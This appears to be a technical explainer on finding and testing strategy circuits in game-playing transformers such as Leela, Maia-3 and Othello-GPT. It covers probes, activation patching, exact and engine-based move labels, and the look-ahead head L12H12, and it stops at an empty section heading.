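# Finding and testing strategy circuits in game-playing transformers

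## Game-playing transformers, strategies and circuits

A game-playing transformer is a neural network of the type that underlies large language models. It takes in a game position, or the moves that led to it, and outputs a probability for each possible next move. It learns its strategy in training, which adjusts millions of numerical weights until the outputs fit the training data. Whatever method of choosing moves results is stored in those weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such methods by working out what a trained network's components compute. Board games suit this work because each position has a short list of legal moves and, as Litman (2026) points out in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, strong chess engines can supply a ground truth for comparison.

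Much of the research concerns three networks. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine built to win. Maia-3 predicts the chess moves that human players of a given strength would make. Othello-GPT is a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello.

### One position through the network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a puzzle that makes a good running example. White is to move, and the only winning move is knight to g6 (column g, row 6). Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. This line is three moves long, counting each player's action as one move.

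Leela represents the chess position as 64 tokens, one per square. A token position is a slot that has its own vector of numbers at every layer; in a language model, each slot holds a word or part of one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the encoding for the same network. Each square starts with 112 numbers, which record the piece there now and in the seven previous positions, along with castling rights and similar facts. Another 64 numbers mark the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move. A learned projection turns all 176 numbers into a vector of 768. The slot for d4 therefore starts with the information that the player to move has a rook there, but nothing about where the black king is.

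That vector of 768 numbers is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write out the two additions that make up a layer, here in slightly simplified notation:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \text{head}_h(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

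Leela has 15 such layers. It also rescales the vector after each addition, a detail that gets in the way of some tools.

The attention heads move information between squares. For each receiving square, a head computes 64 weights that sum to one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from all the squares. Leela has 24 heads per layer, 360 in total, and L12H12 means head 12 in layer 12. The weights come from two sources: a learned match between the contents of the two squares, and a bias that the network computes from the whole board. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), the paper that describes Maia-3's architecture, measures how the patterns from each source vary across positions and squares. For a fixed receiving square, the bias patterns in different positions had an average correlation of 0.77, while those for different receiving squares in the same position had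 almost none (0.005). For the content match, the correlations were 0.23 across positions and 0.82 across squares. So the bias mostly supplies geometry, and the content match mostly picks out which pieces matter in the current position. Some heads in Leela put their weight on the squares a rook could reach, and in the puzzle such a head can pass h4 the information that a rook stands on d4.

The MLP then processes each square separately. In Leela, it expands the square's 768 numbers into 1,024 intermediate units, called MLP neurons, and combines their outputs back into the stream. A hypothetical neuron might respond on h4 when a rook can move there and the enemy king cannot escape.

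After the last layer comes the policy head. It computes one vector $a$ for each square as a place to leave and another vector $b$ for each square as a place to land, and the raw score of a move, its logit, is their product:

$$\text{logit}(s \to t) = a(x_s) \cdot b(x_t)$$

This fills a 64-by-64 table with a logit for each move (pawn promotions need additional handling). The network drops the illegal moves and converts the remaining logits into probabilities, which form its policy. The knight move's logit depends on only two final vectors, those at the knight's current square and at g6. For the coming checkmate on h4 to raise that logit, attention heads must first move information about it to one of those two squares.

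### Lists of moves and boards of squares

Each input slot in Othello-GPT holds a move rather than a square. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, each new disc flips the opponent's discs it encloses, and the player with more discs at the end wins. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) represents each game as a sequence of moves, using a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for every square on which a player can place a disc. The twentieth slot holds the twentieth move, and a mask blocks access to later ones. The network never receives the board, so it needs something equivalent to determine which moves are legal. Everything it has computed about all 64 squares has to fit in the vector at the latest move.

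Li and colleagues trained small models to read from the transformer's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Models with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong, while linear ones never got below 20%, which suggested that the encoding was nonlinear. Nanda and colleagues then changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, and a linear model reached 99.6% accuracy. This showed that the board was encoded linearly in terms of whose piece was on each square. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learn the board's layout from move lists.

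With one token per square, there is much less guessing about where to look. Whatever Leela stores on h4 after layer 10 is in the vector in slot h4 at that depth. The design encourages the network to keep information about a square on that square, because the residual stream carries each square's starting contents forward and the policy head reads a move only from its two squares. It doesn't guarantee this, since attention heads can copy information between any squares. Consistent with this design, Jenner and colleagues found that information about a move typically sits on the squares the move involves. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied a newer Leela network, BT4, on 1,000 positions. The share of causal influence located on the chosen move's source and target squares rose with depth and came close to 100% by layer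 14.

Square tokens also make experiments easier to set up. Many experiments need two positions that differ in one detail. A researcher can simply add a pawn to a board, but with a move list they have to find another legal game that produces the difference. The original Leela has a milder version of this problem because it also takes past positions as input, so Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to use only the current board. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) used the same modified network.

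Using one token per square may also be more efficient. Monroe and colleagues report that a Maia-3 network with 5 million parameters matches human moves 55.4% of the time, compared with 55.7% for Allie, a move-list network with 355 million. They attribute this to each token being able to specialise in its own square without having to represent the whole board. But Maia-3 also has its own attention bias and policy head, so the tokens may not explain the whole result.

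### What the training rewards

| Network | One token per | Layers × heads | Vector width | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | move played | 8 × 8 | 512 | next move in random legal games |
| Maia-3 (23 million parameters) | square | 8 × 16 | 512 | the move a human played |
| Leela (the version Jenner and colleagues studied) | square | 15 × 24 | 768 | the moves a search preferred |

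The dimensions for Maia-3 come from *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), which builds on the same design. The last column matters most when looking for strategy.

The standard Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction is illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Because the moves in these games are random, the ideal network for this task would spread its probability over the legal moves without regard to who wins. It therefore makes sense to look inside the network for a representation of the board and the rules, but its training never rewarded a plan for winning. Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 112,000 championship games, in which the players were trying to win. That version belongs with the networks that imitate people. Its top prediction is illegal 5.17% of the time.

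Maia-3 was trained on fast online games between humans, and it takes both players' Elo ratings (the standard measure of chess strength) as input. The largest version predicts the human move 57.1% of the time. When the rating is low, the move it is trained to predict is often a blunder. Researchers can therefore expect to find that it represents the features of a position that human moves depend on, including those that lead people to make mistakes. When Maia-3 doesn't choose the best move, it may be accurately copying a human error.

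Leela comes closest to being trained to win, although its policy head never trains on wins and losses directly. During self-play, Monte Carlo tree search explores many continuations, guided by the network, and spends most of its visits on the promising ones. The policy head learns to match the share of visits that each move received, and a separate value head learns to predict the result of the game. In effect, the policy head learns to approximate in a single pass the result of a search that takes hundreds of evaluations. This can produce strong play even without search, and a Lichess account that plays from a similar policy network alone has passed a rating of 2600. That strength is a good reason to look for a winning strategy inside the network, but it doesn't guarantee that one is there, because rules of thumb that are right on average also reduce the training error. Sandmann and colleagues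 even found positions where Leela's middle layers favour the correct move but the full network plays another.

### Circuits, heuristics, look-ahead and general algorithms

A circuit is a set of network parts and the connections between them that carry out an identifiable computation. Nanda and colleagues traced a small, unusually clean circuit in Othello-GPT. A square that has received a disc never becomes empty again, so the moves played so far determine which squares are empty. Heads in the first layer copy that information from each past move to the later slots. The vector they write for a played square points almost directly away from the "empty" direction that the linear model had found, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86 (−1 would be exactly opposite). A linear model can tell empty from occupied squares 76.8% of the time before those heads act and 98.9% of the time afterwards.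 Circuits for choosing a good move are far messier. Lin and colleagues draw theirs as graphs, with a separate graph for each candidate move in each position. The nodes are sparse features, which are directions in the activations that often have a readable meaning.

The knight fork shows why it is hard to determine what kind of computation a circuit performs. A knight moves in an L-shape and jumps over other pieces. In Litman's example, it lands on f4, where it attacks the enemy king and queen at once. The king has to escape, and the knight then takes the queen.

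A network could find this move with a heuristic, a rule of thumb that uses features of the current position and is often but not always right. Here the rule would raise the move's score because f4 is a knight's move away from both the king and the queen, without representing the king's escape or the capture that follows. The network could instead use look-ahead, which means representing the later moves (knight on f4, king steps aside, knight takes queen) and letting their outcome affect the score of the first one. Both methods give the same answer on an ordinary fork, so watching a network play forks doesn't show which one it uses. They give different answers when the knight would attack both pieces but the fork doesn't win, for instance because taking the queen would allow checkmate. Even then, a more elaborate heuristic can account for the exception, and a large enough set of heuristics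 becomes hard to distinguish from look-ahead.

A model's internals can also be ambiguous. Litman describes a head in Maia-3, L5H2, that tends to attend from a valuable piece's square to squares where a knight would fork that piece and another. This looks like shape recognition, but a look-ahead computation would also need it as a first step.

A general algorithm is stronger than look-ahead because it gives the right answer across a whole class of positions by the same steps. Nim has one, a short binary calculation on the pile sizes. A network that looks ahead might calculate three moves deep after a sacrifice and hardly at all elsewhere. Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead along a single line in some positions. They did not test whether it compares several lines, which they would call search.

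### Four tools and their limits

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to read a chosen fact out of a network's activations, like the models that recovered the Othello board. High accuracy shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, and a powerful probe may be doing some of the computing itself. Researchers usually check the probe by also training it on a network with random weights, where Li and colleagues' best type of probe got about 26% of squares wrong. To show that the network uses the information, researchers need to change the activations and see how the output changes. Nanda and colleagues pushed Othello-GPT's residual stream along the probe's directions to turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 0.10, compared with 2.72 without the push.

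Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how the output changes. A large change shows that the output depends on that component in the positions tested, but not what the component computes. A small change proves little, because other components may serve a similar function. Lin and colleagues found features with similar functions spread over several of Leela's layers, so removing any one of them had only a weak effect.

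Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the network computes on a different position. For the g6 puzzle, Jenner and colleagues changed the board at h6 so that Leela no longer favored the knight move, then copied vectors from the altered run into the original run, one square and one layer at a time. If copying a vector sharply lowers the knight move's score, that vector held information that was important to the move and that the alteration had changed. The method cannot detect the role of information that is the same in both positions, so its results depend heavily on the choice of the second position.

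The logit lens passes an intermediate layer's activations through the output head, as if the network ended there, to show which move the network would choose at that depth. Litman notes that it misses anything the network stores in directions the head does not use. The simplest version does not work on Leela because of the network's rescaling, so Sandmann and colleagues switch off what the later layers add but keep their rescaling.

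### The order of work

Researchers first need to know the best move, which they get from an exact solution of the game if one exists and from a strong engine otherwise. Without knowing the best move, they cannot tell a strategy from a mistake or know which future moves to look for. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, because they would not have known which line of play its activations should represent when it answered wrongly.

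Next, researchers locate the parts, mostly by ablation and patching, and then use attention patterns, probes and sparse features to describe what those parts compute. A useful description is specific enough that a test could prove it wrong. For example, "this head detects squares from which a knight attacks both king and queen" can be used to predict what should happen on boards that no one has tried yet, whereas "this head helps with tactics" is too vague for that.

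The last step is to test the descriptions. Litman edits fork positions by moving the enemy king to the nearest safe square, so that the same knight move still attacks the queen but no longer gives check. If the description of that imagined head is right, the head should contribute less to the knight move on the edited board. If its contribution stays the same, the head was responding to something else.

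## Computing the best move to compare against

In a game without dice or hidden information, "the best move" has an exact meaning, and a computer can in principle find it by working backwards from the positions where the game is over. This works completely for small games but only partly for Othello and chess, so the labels that researchers compare a network with range from certain to very good. Games with hidden cards need a different standard, based on Nash equilibrium.

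### Working backwards from the end

Give a finished game the value +1 if the player whose turn it would be has won, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Every other position then gets its value from the positions one move later. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, states the rule, here in slightly different notation:

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} \text{result}(s) & \text{if the game is over} \\ \max_a \, -V(s \cdot a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

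Here $s \cdot a$ is the position after move $a$, and $V$ is the value of a position for the player to move. The minus sign is needed because the opponent moves next, and the opponent's gain is the first player's loss. The quantity inside the maximum, $Q(s,a) = -V(s \cdot a)$, is the value of move $a$. This calculation is called minimax or backward induction.

In the tic-tac-toe position below, X is to move and the numbers mark the three empty squares.

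```
X X 3
O O 6
X O 9
```

The game can finish in only five ways from here, so the whole calculation fits in a few lines:

- If X takes 3, the top row is complete and X wins. The value of this move is +1.
- If X takes 6, O can take 3, after which X fills 9 and the game is a draw. O could also take 9, but then X takes 3 and wins. O prefers the draw, so the value is 0.
- If X takes 9, O can take 6 and win, or take 3 and let X draw with 6. O prefers to win, so the value is −1.

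The position is therefore worth +1 to X, and 3 is the only best move. Minimax scores each move against the opponent's best reply, so taking 6 is worth a draw even though a careless opponent might still lose from there.

A program can do the same for the entire game. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small language models on tic-tac-toe and computed the best moves for all 5,478 legally reachable positions, 4,520 of them unfinished.

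In Connect Four, players drop discs into the seven columns of an upright grid and try to line up four. The game is far larger, with about 4.5 trillion positions according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026). Böck (2025) classified all of them as won, drawn or lost in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*. The program started from full boards and stepped back one disc at a time. At each step it marked a position as won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, as drawn if the best available move leads to a draw, and as lost otherwise. This method, called retrograde analysis, took 47 hours on one processor core and produced an 89.6 GB table.

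Win, draw and loss don't always single out one move. Here X is again to move:

```
X X 3
4 O O
7 O X
```

X can win at once on 3. X can also take 4, which blocks O's middle row and threatens to complete both the top row and the left column. O can stop only one of these, so X wins two moves later. Both 3 and 4 have the value +1, while 7 loses because O replies with 4. Nagar and Tan break such ties by speed, scoring a win as 10 minus the number of moves it takes and a loss as −10 plus that number. Counting from this position, taking 3 scores 9, taking 4 scores 7 and taking 7 scores −8, so only 3 counts as best. These labels mark a network that plays 4 as wrong even though 4 also guarantees a win, so readers need to know which convention an accuracy figure uses.

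### Two rules for Nim

In some games, a short rule replaces the calculation. In the simplest version of Nim, players take turns removing one, two or three objects from a single pile, and whoever takes the last object wins. *Nimbers Are Inevitable* (Lemoine and Viennot, 2010) gives the form of minimax suited to games without draws: a position is winning if at least one move leads to a losing position, and losing otherwise.

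An empty pile is losing for the player to move, because the opponent has just taken the last object. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 are winning, because the player can empty them. A pile of 4 is losing, because every move leaves the opponent 1, 2 or 3. Piles of 5, 6 and 7 are winning, because the player can leave 4, and 8 is losing again. The pattern repeats, so the winning strategy is to leave a multiple of four. With 10 objects, the only winning move is to take two.

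The standard game has several piles, and a player may take any number of objects from one of them. Whoever takes the last object again wins. The rule here uses the exclusive-or of the pile sizes (XOR for short, written ⊕). To compute it, write the sizes in binary and put a 1 under each column that contains an odd number of 1s. The winning strategy is to make the result zero. For piles of 3, 4 and 5:

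| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 2, so the player to move can win by bringing it to zero. This requires changing one pile of size $x$ to $x \oplus 2$. Doing so would turn 4 into 6 or 5 into 7, which is illegal because piles can only shrink, but it would turn 3 into 1, which is legal. The only winning move is therefore to take two objects from the pile of three, leaving piles of 1, 4 and 5.

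In *Sharing Nim and Enumeration of Nim Characteristics*, Kim (2020) traces the two-step proof to Charles Bouton's work of 1901. First, any move from a zero position produces a non-zero one. The move changes exactly one pile, so at least one binary digit of that pile flips, and the column containing it no longer has an even number of 1s. Second, a player who faces a non-zero result $S$ can always restore zero. Some pile $x$ must have a 1 in the leftmost column where $S$ has a 1. Replacing $x$ with $x \oplus S$ turns this digit from 1 to 0 and changes nothing to its left, so the new number is smaller and the move is legal. A player who keeps restoring zero will eventually make the last move, since the finished game, with every pile empty, is a zero position.

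The second step also gives the number of winning moves, which equals the number of piles with a 1 in that leftmost column and is always odd. Lemoine and Viennot's example has piles of 7, 5, 4 and 2, whose exclusive-or is 4. A player can win by reducing the 7 to 3, reducing the 5 to 1 or removing the 4. If the test data listed only one of these moves as correct, the other two would be counted as mistakes.

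A rule like this is more useful to an interpretability researcher than a table of answers. It works for piles of any size, including sizes that were not in a network's training data, and it gives the researcher an intermediate quantity to probe for. Few games have such a rule. In Chomp, for example, players take turns removing rectangular chunks from a grid and try to avoid the poisoned corner square. A program can find the winning moves on a particular board by recursion, but the optimal strategy remains hard to describe in general, as Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) point out in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*.

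### How much of Othello and chess has an exact answer

*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proves by computer that the standard 8-by-8 game is a draw with perfect play. This is a weak solution, which gives the value of the starting position and a strategy that secures at least that value against any opponent. A strong solution, such as Böck's table for Connect Four, gives the value of every position that can arise. The difference matters for labelling because a strategy that guarantees a draw may pass up a win when the opponent blunders. Takizawa doesn't guarantee that the Othello program punishes blunders, and considers a strong solution intractable for a game with around 10²⁸ positions.

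The weak solution cannot label most positions in the random games used to train the standard Othello-GPT, because both sides blunder so often. Semi-strong solving, an intermediate standard that Takizawa later worked out and has achieved on a 6-by-6 board, would not label most of them either. It covers the positions that can arise when one player always chooses the best move and the other plays anything, and random games soon reach positions outside that set.

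A researcher could still compute exact values for a modest test set of positions from the last 36 moves of an Othello game, though some positions would take much longer than others. Takizawa's proof required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. The Othello engine Edax solved them, searching about a billion positions for each on average. Exact values for the first 24 moves are mostly impractical to compute.

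Chess has no solution even in the weak sense. As of September 2026, a solution was still only a prediction, such as Musk's forecast reported by Dornbusch (2026) in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*. Endgame tablebases, computed backwards from checkmate, store the result of every position with at most seven pieces, counting the kings. Extending them to eight pieces means going from about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ legal positions to 3.8 × 10¹⁶, according to *Op1*, an article from the free chess site Lichess, which adds that full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon".

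Lichess does offer a partial set. It covers most positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same column, so that neither can promote unless something is captured first. These positions make up 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach.

Tablebase labels don't match the rules of chess exactly. The tables leave out castling, which hardly ever matters with so few pieces. A more serious problem is the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Some tables measure the distance to checkmate, or to the next capture or promotion, and ignore this rule, so they can list a win where the opponent could claim a draw. The seven-piece tables that Lichess uses do account for it. The main limitation is that tablebases cover only positions with few pieces, while most of a chess game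 happens with far more than eight on the board. Endgames are also an unusual sample of chess, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the correct line can look highly artificial.

### Engines and puzzles

For the rest of chess, researchers use a strong engine, which searches many moves ahead and then estimates who is winning. Tablebases show how often such estimates are wrong. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tested an older Leela network on millions of positions with three or four pieces. With a search of 400 simulations per move, it played every three-piece position correctly but still made mistakes with four. In one position, Leela chose a move that only draws when two king moves would have won. It switched to a winning move after about 12,000 simulations. A label from a short search would have been wrong, with no sign of the error in the engine's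 output. Researchers can remove some of these errors by running the engine for longer and dropping the positions where its choice changes, but errors that appear in both searches will remain.

Engine labels may be least reliable on the edited boards that circuit experiments often use. Takizawa suspected that Edax's estimates had large systematic errors in positions that rarely come up in real games, and a board with a pawn added or a king moved can be just as unusual. Each edited position needs its own analysis, preferably one that ends in a forced win or a tablebase result.

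Engines also give different scores to moves that are equally good under perfect play. For example, an engine might score two drawing moves at +0.12 and +0.15 pawns, and a test that accepts only the top choice would count the first as an error. It is safer to accept every move within a small margin of the best score, although the size of that margin is a judgement call.

A puzzle with a single winning line avoids most of these difficulties. Only one move works at each of the solver's turns, and if the replies are forced too, the solution gives the whole principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. In the knight-to-g6 puzzle that Jenner and colleagues used, the researcher therefore knows to look for the rook's later move to h4. However, puzzles introduce selection bias because they are chosen for their sharp, forcing tactics. A network that looks ahead in puzzles may not do so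 in a quiet position with several reasonable moves.

### Measuring agreement with optimal play

The most common measure is the share of positions in which the network chooses an optimal move. When several moves are equally good, any of them should count:

$$A^*(s) = \{a : Q(s,a) = V(s)\}$$

A network's policy spreads probability over many moves, so researchers can either check whether its most probable move is one of the best moves or add up the probability it gives to all the best moves.

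The share of optimal moves counts all errors equally. Value loss, $V(s) - Q(s,a)$, measures how much value a move loses. In the first tic-tac-toe position above, it is 0 for taking 3, 1 for taking 6 (a win becomes a draw) and 2 for taking 9 (a win becomes a loss). Haque and colleagues counted a move as a mistake if it changed the result, which means its value loss was above zero. In endings with a king and one pawn on each side, the stronger of their two Leela networks made 20,884 mistakes in 4.73 million positions (0.44%) without search, and 423 with 400 simulations.

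Value loss cannot measure errors in positions where every move leads to the same result. In a lost Nim position, for example, every move loses, so every move has a value loss of zero and a random player gets a perfect score. Haque and colleagues kept only positions where different moves lead to different results. An average that includes the other positions overstates how well the model plays.

Even among the remaining positions, some are much easier to get right by luck. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, a random legal player finds the one winning move out of 12 about 8% of the time. With 7, 5, 4 and 2 there are three winning moves out of 18, and luck alone gives 17%. The chance level for a position is the number of optimal moves divided by the number of legal ones. A natural measure of skill is the fraction of the distance between chance and perfection that the network covers:

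$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

Nagar and Tan's results for their best model show why this matters. The formula reproduces their skill figures to within rounding.

| Legal moves in the position | Accuracy | Random legal player | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | 83.1% | 76.0% | 29.7% |
| Five or more | 63.6% | 39.2% | 40.2% |

The model's accuracy is much higher when it has few moves to choose from, but a random player already gets 76.0% on those positions. The model beat a random player by only 7.1 of the 24 points available there, compared with 24.4 of 60.8 on positions with five or more legal moves. Accuracy also depends on the mix of positions in the test. If 80% of the test positions came from the top row of the table and 20% from the bottom row, this model would score 79.2%. With the proportions reversed, the same model would score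 67.5%.

The source of the test positions also matters. Kong and colleagues trained a Connect Four agent in the style of AlphaZero, whose self-play and search method Leela also copies. The agent chose an optimal move 78.5% of the time in games against itself, but in only 33 of 56 positions (59%) reached by random moves. Their solver gives faster wins higher scores, so some of these misses may be moves that still win, but more slowly. They didn't correct for chance, which could account for part of the gap, but a network's own games aren't a sufficient test.

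A simple rule such as "complete a line if you can, otherwise block" would easily beat a random player. Skill above chance therefore shows that a network has learned something about good moves, but not whether it has learned a heuristic or a general algorithm. The measure is most informative when it is close to zero. The standard Othello-GPT learned from random legal moves, so its skill should be about zero, even though many of its moves will happen to be optimal. A result near zero would confirm that the network has no winning strategy to find.

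### Choosing a game

| Game | Source of the best move | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | minimax over all 5,478 positions | conventions for ties and speed |
| Nim | exclusive-or of the pile sizes | several winning moves, or none |
| Connect Four | complete table, plus search for the fastest win | conventions for ties and speed |
| Othello, last 36 moves | exact search, one position at a time | heavy computation |
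| Chess, up to seven pieces | tablebase | fifty-move rule in some tables |
| Chess, most of the game | engine or puzzles | engine misjudgements, unrepresentative positions |

The choice of game is mostly a trade-off between having certain labels and having networks worth explaining. In tic-tac-toe and Nim, any disagreement with the label is the network's error, and a researcher can check a proposed circuit on every tic-tac-toe position or on Nim piles of any size. But a network could memorise most of tic-tac-toe, and what it learns there may have little in common with how a strong player chooses moves. Anyone can download strong chess networks, but in most chess positions the "best move" is another program's estimate.

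Connect Four is a useful middle ground because exact labels are available for far more positions than a network of ordinary size could memorise. Endgames with seven or fewer pieces offer a similar compromise for studying Leela itself, since the answers are certain and the network is strong, provided researchers limit their conclusions to endgames until someone tests them on positions with more pieces.

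## Locating the squares and attention heads that carry a planned move

Once researchers know the best move, they can look for the parts of the network that produce it. Leela has 64 squares at each of 15 layers, plus 360 attention heads, so they need to rank these parts before studying any of them closely. Jenner and colleagues ranked them with activation patching, and later studies of Leela have mostly reused their method.

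The researchers wanted to know whether Leela looks ahead. A move's target square is the square where the piece lands. In the running puzzle, the knight's move and the pawn's capture of the knight both have the target g6, and the rook's checkmating move has the target h4. If Leela looks ahead here, the information it stores on h4 should affect its decision about the knight.

### Choosing puzzles that a weaker network fails

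The starting point was about 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a solution at least three moves long. Rules of thumb are enough to solve many of these, and such puzzles reveal little about look-ahead. To remove them, Jenner and colleagues brought in a much weaker chess network called Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 parameters compared with Leela's 109 million. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

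- Little Demon 2 gave none of the solver's moves more than 10% probability.
- Leela gave every one of those moves at least 50%.
- Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply at least 50%.

The last condition uses the weak network to check that the reply is obvious, so there is a single third move to look for inside Leela.

About 22,500 puzzles, 2.5% of the original set, passed the filter. Jenner and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them to improve the later results. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, the follow-up study by Cruz, describes the same filter with thresholds of 5% and 70%, so it is worth checking the released code before repeating the work.

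In a post about the project, Jenner recalls that the first experiments used ordinary tactics puzzles and gave small, noisy effects. The results became cleaner as soon as the team filtered out the puzzles that the weak network could solve. In the remaining positions, Leela does something that a tiny network can't, which makes them a good place to look for a sophisticated mechanism.

### Building a contrast position

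Activation patching copies activations from a second board. A randomly chosen puzzle is a poor choice because it differs from the original in almost every way, which makes many parts of the network appear important. The ideal second board differs from the original in one small detail that ruins the best move for a reason that is hard to see.

For the knight puzzle, a pawn on h6 is such a detail. It stands between h4 and the black king on h8, so the rook can no longer give checkmate from h4, which was the purpose of the knight sacrifice. But the pawn doesn't attack g6 or interfere with the knight's move, so a network that evaluates the move by its immediate surroundings should change its output very little.

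Jenner and colleagues automated the search for these details. For each puzzle, a program generates every board that results from adding one pawn, removing one pawn, or moving one other piece to an empty square. After discarding illegal boards, this usually leaves a few hundred candidates. The program then applies four tests:

1. Leela's probability for the original best move must fall below 10%. Otherwise there is no change in the output to explain.
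2. Little Demon 2's log odds for that move (a measure explained below) must not fall by more than 0.2. This removes changes with an obvious effect, such as an enemy pawn that attacks the target square.
3. Leela must not judge the new board to be much better for the player to move. This removes changes that only create a better alternative, such as an enemy queen left where a piece can take it.
4. Among the boards that remain, the program picks the one that changes Little Demon 2's move probabilities the least.

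This procedure should transfer to other games, since it needs only a strong network, a weak one and a list of small legal edits. The program chooses boards that the weak network barely distinguishes, which steers patching towards mechanisms that the weak network lacks.

### Patching one square at one layer

With both boards ready, the procedure for one puzzle has four steps:

1. Run Leela on the original board and record the log odds of the best move.
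2. Run Leela on the contrast board and save the residual stream vector of every square after every layer.
3. Run Leela on the original board again, but at one chosen layer replace one square's vector with the saved one. The later layers then carry on from this mixture.
4. Record how far the log odds of the best move have fallen.

Repeating the last two steps for all 64 squares and 15 layers takes 960 runs per puzzle. The resulting map for each layer shows how much the decision depends on the information stored at each square in that layer.

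### From log odds to probabilities

If a network gives a move probability $p$, the odds are $p/(1-p)$ and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% corresponds to log odds of zero. The measure suits this work because of how Leela turns logits into probabilities. If $z_m$ is the logit of move $m$, then

$$\ln\frac{p_m}{1-p_m} = z_m - \ln\sum_{j \neq m} e^{z_j}$$

An intervention that takes 1 off the move's logit and leaves the other logits alone therefore always takes 1 off its log odds. Its effect on the probability depends on the starting point. When the log odds fall by $\Delta$, the odds shrink by a factor of $e^{\Delta}$, and the new probability is

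$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,e^{\Delta}}$$

The table applies this formula to three reductions discussed below. The second row starts from 70.7%, the probability that Sandmann and colleagues report for the knight move to g6.

| Probability before | After a fall of 0.55 | After a fall of 1.5 | After a fall of 1.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 18% | 13% |
| 70.7% | 58% | 35% | 27% |
| 90% | 84% | 67% | 58% |
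| 99% | 98% | 96% | 94% |

A fall of 1.88 in log odds would usually drop a move from first place if its probability started at 50%, but not if it started at 99%. Published averages in log odds therefore don't measure how often an intervention changes the move that Leela plays.

### Which squares matter

In the knight puzzle, the most important square in the early layers is h6, where the two boards differ. It is h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers.

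The first and last of these follow from how the experiment and the network work. The inputs differ only at h6, so every later difference starts there, and the knight move's logit depends on the final vector at g6. The square h4 is special because the rook will land there two moves later. It is empty at the start and plays no direct part in the knight's move, so neither of the earlier reasons applies to it.

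The same pattern holds on average over the whole set of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues found that patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88. Excluding the first and third moves' target squares and the altered square, the largest effect from any square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. This is a demanding comparison because the third move's target is fixed in advance, while the 0.55 comes from picking the square with the largest effect out of 61 after the fact.

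The effect varies a lot around this average. In *38.3*, a podcast interview (Filan 2024), Jenner said that effects tend to be large where they appear at all, often cutting a move's probability from 50% or 60% to about 10%, but that some puzzles show essentially no effect even after filtering. The team looked at some of these puzzles and could explain them away, though Jenner granted that this might not persuade readers.

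### One head that links the third move to the first

Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time to find out which heads carry information about h4 to the knight's squares. Patching L12H12 had a much larger average effect than patching any other head.

L12H12 has 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of receiving and sending squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest was the one that carries information from the third move's target to the first move's target (from h4 to g6 in the running example). If the largest weight fell on a random pair, this would happen in about 0.02% of puzzles.

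Jenner and colleagues then set only that weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Removing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The size of the single weight's effect is striking because the network has about 1.5 million attention weights in total. The finding also fits the patching results, in which the third move's target becomes less important around layer 12 and the first move's target becomes more important.

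The paper describes L12H12 as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. The phrase refers only to the order of the moves on the board, since this all happens in a single pass through the network. The same result means that the drop from removing the weight is less than 1.5 in most puzzles, so Leela must often have other routes or make the decision in another way.

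When the team measured the value head's log odds of winning instead of the log odds of the best move, the third move's target square and L12H12 were still important. The only new finding was that another attention head, L14H3, also strongly affected the value prediction.

### Heads that follow the moves of a piece

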